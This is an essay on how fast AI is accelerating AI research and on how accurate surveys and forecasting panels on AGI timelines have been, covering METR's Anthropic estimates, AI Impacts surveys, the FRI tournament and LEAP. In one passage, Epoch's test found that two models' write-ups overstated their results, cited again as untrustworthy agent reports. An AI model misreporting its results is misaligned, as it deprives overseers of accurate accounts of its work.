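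Anthropic's 4x figure is harder to interpret. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that, taken literally, it would mean Anthropic valued having its AI as much as having employees without AI who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He considers this very unlikely, and has estimated uplift for all AI research work at 1.7x. In a May 2026 review, METR found that an Anthropic staff survey cited in a February report provided little evidence, because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

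Another approach starts from what employees produce. In July 2026 METR calculated what an eightfold increase in code would imply for Anthropic's researchers. If they had spent half their time coding before AI, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8x. The uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. If its code is twice as long as necessary, the real increase is fourfold, and the first formula gives 2x.

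### Progress at the companies

An uplift figure doesn't show whether AI models are improving faster. METR studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, and after October 2025 they rose by about 29 points a year, according to a METR chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

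METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. With a total speedup of 1.9x, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a speedup of roughly 1.7x. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR wouldn't be surprised if the total were 1.3x or 3x.

The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4x. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but outsiders can't check this without the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by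 only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had crossed it, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

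By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation. Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

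Epoch AI tested one part of research directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

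### How most of this can be true

Most of the disagreement disappears if we follow a single speed-up through the process. Suppose AI lets researchers produce eight times as much useful code, which makes them 2.8 times as productive by METR's formula. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress is then 1.8 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same. Overall model progress speeds up by less, because some of it comes from larger training runs, and faster coding doesn't make those runs larger. An engineer can therefore honestly report producing eight times as much useful code at a company whose models are improving less than twice as fast as before.

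How much AI speeds up research also depends on the type of task. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research), Greenblatt estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. AI companies have plenty of such work, such as making a program run faster. But testing ideas for new training methods is expensive, so inventing one depends on choosing the right ideas to test. AI could therefore speed up a company's research a great deal while people still came up with most of the important ideas.

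The claim that only humans can have this kind of judgement can be tested. Early results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites, suggest that Claude Opus 5 is as good as human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch's test suggests that this hasn't yet made AI good at inventing methods.

Google DeepMind's two statements can both be true. AI can make a major contribution while progress continues at its old rate, if progress would otherwise have slowed as research got harder. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about the most recent gains, and the head of a lab has reasons to sound optimistic about its AI.

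The highest estimates are much harder to believe. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported uplift of up to 12x by October 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses Greenblatt's formula to calculate that even at 7x, Anthropic should be willing to lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, before giving up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Losing 30% of the computing power slows software progress to 85% of its former speed, and researchers would have to work about 1.3 times as fast to make up for it.

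Tadepalli considers this 1.3x a more realistic estimate of uplift. It is probably too low, because the comparison was with GPT-5.2, an older model that already helped researchers, rather than with no AI. But GPT-5.2 would have had to provide more than 5x uplift for the total to reach 7x.

Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration METR should credit to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, since otherwise they would have more ideas than they could test. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute in proportion to uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in uplift. Combined with the 1.10x to 1.12x speedup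 that Tadepalli calculates for a 1.3x uplift, this gives about 1.4x, which is well below METR's main estimate but matches the one that includes other companies' models.

Anthropic may have bought those chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, which would make AI an indirect cause of the acceleration. But the direct cause matters more for a forecast. A company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has trained one, but it has to wait for chip factories and power stations to be built. If more chips produced half the acceleration, the acceleration will be harder to sustain than the forecasts for 2027 assume.

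### What the model leaves out

The model's creators have doubts about it too. In August Lifland moved its dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. Lifland had done the same with the group's previous model and was glad of it. Lifland also thought that a shortage of good training data could slow progress, whereas the model assumes that data improve at the same rate as algorithms. Brendan Halstead worried that AI's unreliable reasoning or failure to do what people want might become the main obstacle to an Automated Coder. A company can't hand over its code to agents whose reports it doesn't trust, and the overstated write-ups in Epoch's test are an example of this problem.

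The model may also underestimate the speed of AI progress. Halstead pointed out that it hadn't included the latest plans for spending on chips and leaves out AI's help in designing and making them. But real research has more stages than the model, and some must happen one after another. To allow for this, Halstead gave a 25% chance that progress from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task would take at least six months, however quickly it happened in the simulation.

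Tadepalli's main objection is to this last stretch, where the model assumes that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that can do all other intellectual work mostly takes more AI research. People who expect AGI late usually dispute this, because they think other kinds of work require data that companies will be slow to collect. METR's findings concern well-specified tasks at one AI company, so they aren't evidence on that question. An AI researcher can run thousands of coding experiments overnight, but if it needs to learn from a year of a shop's orders and sales, it has to wait a year for the data. It could avoid the wait only by finding a way to learn shopkeeping from simulations or from far less experience.

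## What surveys and forecasting panels say, and how accurate they have been

A date from the AI Futures Model depends on one forecaster's guess about coding uplift. Surveys and panels reduce this reliance on one person by asking many people for a date directly. Few of those people explain their answers, so readers have to judge the answers by how the surveyors asked the question and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

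### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. It emails people who have published at leading AI conferences, and it has asked nearly the same questions since 2016. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and of full automation of labour.

| Survey | Researchers who replied | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
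|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward by 13 years in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT's release between the last two surveys probably explains most of the change, although AI Impacts also invited authors from more conferences in 2023. Hadshar lists two surveys by other researchers that gave dates for similar milestones: 2068 in the 2018 survey and 2060 in the 2019 survey. The change looks more gradual when measured as the number of years from each survey to its forecast date, which fell from 45 in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

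In 2023, AI Impacts emailed a survey to 18,459 working addresses, offering $50 for taking part, and 15% responded. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, though most other groups responded at similar rates. A bigger worry is that the researchers were chosen for having published at AI conferences, which doesn't show that they can forecast where AI research will lead.

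### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts words each question about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents name the years by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give its probability within set numbers of years. If people had a definite timeline in mind, both versions would recover it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found a large gap between the two. These are the median answers for HLMI:

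| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| In how many years will it have a 10% chance? | 5 years |
| In how many years will it have a 50% chance? | 20 years |
| In how many years will it have a 90% chance? | 50 years |
| How likely is it within 10 years? | 10% |
| How likely is it within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely is it within 40 years? | 50% |

Typical respondents gave HLMI even odds by 2043 if they were asked to name a year, but by 2063 if they were asked to give a probability. Forecasts for individual jobs differed in the same way. Of the respondents who named a year for even odds on an AI shop assistant, 85% chose 2043 or earlier, but the other group gave a median probability of only 50% for 2043.

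The numbers in a question may influence the answers. Someone who reads "within 10 years" and "within 40 years" may assume that both are sensible dates to consider, and spread their probability accordingly. Whatever the cause, AI Impacts got its published date of 2047 by combining the two groups' answers, and would have published a different date if it had used only one version of the question.

Wording can change answers far more when probabilities are small. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percent gave a median chance of 5% that humans would be extinct by 2100. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

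### Turning thousands of answers into one date

Surveyors also have to choose how to combine the answers. They can't usefully average them, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 784,000, while the median was 70.

AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median, which can give a very different result. Suppose five researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2050 at 0%, 1%, 4%, 85% and 95%. The mean is 37% and the median is 4%, both far below the two high estimates. Opinion about full automation of labour is split in a similar way, with one large group of answers for 2080 and 2100 near 0% and another near 100%.

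Statisticians sometimes recommend a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is almost the same, 5.05%, even though the lower forecast is a tenth as large. The geometric method gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. Adamczewski couldn't use it here because many of the fitted curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the whole result zero.

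By taking medians and merging the questions about tasks and occupations, Adamczewski gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore yield 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the date for a 50% chance. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and merging the two questions doesn't remove the contradiction between their answers. The range of opinion is more useful than a summary such as "experts expect AGI in 2047". The middle half of researchers gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048, and a quarter saw practically no chance of full automation by then.

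### Superforecasters who disagreed with themselves

AI researchers may know little about forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute also recruited people with a track record in it. Its 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for four months. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win money for accuracy. For questions that nobody can score for decades, the institute rewarded people for predicting what other good forecasters would answer. The institute ran a follow-up survey of participants just after the tournament, from November 2022 to February 2023, without prizes or teamwork.

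Hadshar sets the two lots of answers side by side:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: year with a 50% chance of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Tournament: chance that Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 21% | 46% |
| Tournament: the same by 2100 | 75% | 87% |
| Follow-up: chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Follow-up: chance of transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
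| Follow-up: chance that the world economy grows more than 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060 but AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Part of the gap comes from the definitions. "Advanced AI" had to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. "AGI" meant AI that can cheaply replace human labour altogether, or that changes the world about as much. A forecaster could easily expect advanced AI to arrive decades before AGI.

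The question about Bostrom is a closer match because it is also about AGI. A straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% by 2070, three times the figure they gave when the institute asked them directly. They may have thought that Bostrom would apply the term "AGI" loosely. ChatGPT's release can't explain the gap, because it came out during the follow-up survey and should have raised the later answers.

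The last two rows can't both be right. They describe the same event, because the follow-up survey defined transformative AI as economic growth above 15% in a year. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the chance by 2100 must be at least as high, but both groups put it lower. Careful, well-trained forecasters wouldn't make this mistake about next year's election. The inconsistency suggests that many of them had no settled view about AI in 2070 and made up a number when asked.

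Other forecasters with good records gave much earlier dates around the same time. Samotsvety, a team that has won forecasting competitions, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, with AGI defined as passing a hard version of the Turing test. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had two lists of tests, one slightly easier than the tournament's "advanced AI" and one slightly harder. In October 2022 its users gave 2028 for the easier list and 2040 for the harder one, compared with the superforecasters' 2060 for "advanced AI". By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets' central estimates for AGI were in the 2030s.

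### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked about AGI under its strict definition, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional at a limited cost. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Together, the superforecasters' two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047.

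In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the AI specialists did. They now expect a harder milestone three years earlier than the experts do. They also changed their minds faster during the panel's first nine months. On Nate Silver's scale of technologies' importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, their average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.5 to 7.9. The experts' average rose from 7.9 to 8.1, and the public's hardly moved.

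A footnote in the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition compares AI with the best person instead of the 90th percentile and doesn't mention cost. If some panelists used one definition and some used the other, the medians combine forecasts of two different milestones.

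An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel in November 2025, originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. A reader commented that the post had misreported the result.

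The reader was right. The institute had asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each description as the best match. This is like asking what share of the vote a candidate will get. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The two numbers are equal only in a special case. If there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, the expected share is also 23%. But a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer, while expecting most panelists to choose another description.

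One of the report's authors at first defended treating the answers as probabilities. The institute changed its wording in December 2025 and now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid description. The AGI question from spring 2026 also depends on what the panel will think, but it asks for the probability of a majority, so its answers are probabilities.

Critics also thought the slow description was too fast to be the lowest option. In it, AI completes about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots make coffee in some homes. The institute replied that people only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could still pick "slow". That is a fair answer to the complaint about speed, but it doesn't address uneven progress. The slow description also says that AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which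 was already wrong by the end of 2026, when AI had proved famous conjectures. A panelist in 2030 may have to choose between three descriptions that are each right about some abilities and badly wrong about others.

### Different groups, different dates

The people who build AI expect capable AI sooner than the panels do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP, contrasts its experts with industry leaders who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027.

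*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The researchers disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI research would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have known about unreleased models, or they may have joined their companies because they already thought AGI was near.

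The same selection affects other groups. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety, and that researchers who worry mainly about AI's present harms tend not to attend the same meetings. Most participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect AGI-like systems within a few years. They have less of a stake in AI than company staff, but probably also know less about it first-hand, so they may be repeating what the companies told them.

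Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will accelerate its own development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 29% of the researchers who considered the argument for an "intelligence explosion" thought it likely to be broadly right, and 47% thought it unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI could progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic became 1.9 times as fast, which is well short of threefold but much more than most people expected by 2026.

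### The early predictions

Anyone who predicts AGI soon has to account for the many people who did so before and were wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

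*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, looks for patterns in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those that nobody could check yet.

A date about 20 years away is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest people but far enough that the forecaster will probably have retired before it can be checked. LEAP's medians of 2047 and 2050 were in this range, 21 and 24 years away when panelists gave them. They could still be right, since AGI will at some point be 20 years away. But if people have given roughly that answer since the 1950s regardless of what AI could do, it carries little information about AI.

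Simon and Minsky were prominent people who gave their own views, and we remember them because they were so wrong. In 2016, researchers estimated that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away, which is outside the usual range, and they have since revised their dates in response to progress. Modern forecasters have also made many predictions about specific scores and dates, and some of these can now be checked.

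### Forecasts from 2022

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants gave these probabilities to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
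| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplied together, the experts' probabilities for the four results are about 65 times as high as the superforecasters'. The results aren't independent, because they all depended on language models improving quickly after 2022, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, the ratio would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

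Across all the settled questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts in their own fields. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters came closer. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Expecting technology to change slowly made the superforecasters more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Because both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen, it is less likely that a general distrust of new technology, or of machine rivals, explains the forecasters' mistakes about AI.

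Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over one year. Around the start of 2025, 421 volunteers forecast where AI would be by the end of it, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened:

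| Question | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, 1 = human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
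| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. It had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the volunteers had an easier task than the second column suggests. Half of the volunteers expected HLMI by 2030, but the group still underestimated revenue by almost half. The revenue figure they started from was partly out of date, but correcting it and tripling the result would still have given only about $19 billion. They also expected public worry about technology to grow far more than it did.

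Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared a wider range of forecasts with what had happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
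|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, who was higher than most | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
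| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% is more likely to raise a score of 10% to 20% than to 12%.

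The panel made the same mistake when forecasting time horizons. In spring 2026 the best 80% horizon the panelists knew of was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies doubling about every seven months, the rate before 2024. Doubling every four months would have given just over six hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

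Experts also gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters gave even odds by 2028, and the public by 2037. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week. If its 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, as it was for earlier models, AI has already reached the eight-hour horizon.

### The mathematics that hardly anyone expected

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, and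 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave 81% and the most pessimistic 30%. These figures don't show how much probability the experts put on 2026, but if the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 7% by the end of 2026. On the same assumption, the researchers' even odds by 2054 imply about 5%. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. All three forecasts therefore gave what happened a very low probability, and the gap between 2040 and 2054 made almost no difference.

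An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. This one is harder to excuse because the scores on FrontierMath and at the Olympiad also came earlier than forecast. Todd had assumed that AI would be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving hard problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict the result in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

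AI may have improved just as quickly at forecasting itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought one or two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models had probably caught up on its own test by July 2026. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that works with superforecasters, objects that the test compares new models with answers people gave in a single round in 2024. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Even if the superforecasters win, AI is close enough to them that Cowen's guess looks much better than Silver's.

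### What was right, and what came too soon

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. This was a fairly easy prediction, because GDP and employment seldom change much in 18 months. The outcome is still evidence against the view that high benchmark scores would quickly lead to large job losses.

Company leaders were often too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses:

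- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one hit was the Olympiad gold medal.

The score of one in five is less damning than it sounds, because the site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions and treats one that comes true a few months late like one that never comes true. Amodei's date was too early, but AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. Hinton's date passed years ago, and his prediction still hasn't come true. Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. That rule would have worked well for recent software predictions, but Hinton's would still have been wrong.

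*AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts. By the AI Futures Project's own count in August 2026, events had moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. At that rate, an event set two years after the scenario's publication in April 2025 would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, and in November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was also five months ahead of it. The project's official forecasts were more cautious, with medians later than the scenario's dates.

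### From 18 months to several decades

So far, the evidence doesn't support trusting the long-range forecasts of whoever did best on the short-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had no significant correlation with their views about long-term risks, though those views were forecasts of catastrophe, not of when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's comparison is more direct because it concerns timing. The volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate in their predictions about 2025.

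This makes sense if the two sides mostly agree about benchmarks. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 and Ege Erdil expected it to take decades, but they disagree mainly about how much high benchmark scores matter. Both would predict a year of higher scores. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate the optimists expect and more useful at the rate the sceptics expect. The results mostly fit, except that revenue, a sign of usefulness, grew faster than even the optimists predicted.

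How far a forecaster should move a distant date therefore depends on how they arrived at it. Suppose someone in early 2025 expected a milestone in 2045 because it was 34 doublings of the time horizon away, at seven months each. If each doubling takes four months, the same reasoning gives 2036. Someone else may have chosen 2045 because they think AI lacks an ability that time horizons don't measure, such as learning on the job. The faster trend gives that person little reason to change the date, but they should move it if agents that run a shop for a year start to get better at it as they go.

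Forecasts that cover a decade are a better test, but there are few of them. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026, write a bestselling book by 2049, and perform surgery by 2053. ChatGPT was writing such essays by the end of 2022. Because the essay forecast was about four years too late, the book forecast may be too late as well. The essay result is weaker evidence about surgery, which is physical work, the area where AI has surprised forecasters least.

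The direction of the error has also changed over time. Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were decades too early, while researchers' forecasts in the past ten years have mostly been too late. Moving the 1967 forecasts earlier to correct for the kind of pessimism seen in 2024 would have made them worse. The recent forecasts were too late because people kept expecting a fast trend to return to its old speed. A forecaster who has fixed that mistake shouldn't subtract more years just because other people's forecasts were too late.

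The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and AI specialists gave 9%. If he has said so, the specialists will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the result will be hardly any evidence for the superforecasters' view, because they gave that outcome 99% and the specialists gave it 91%.
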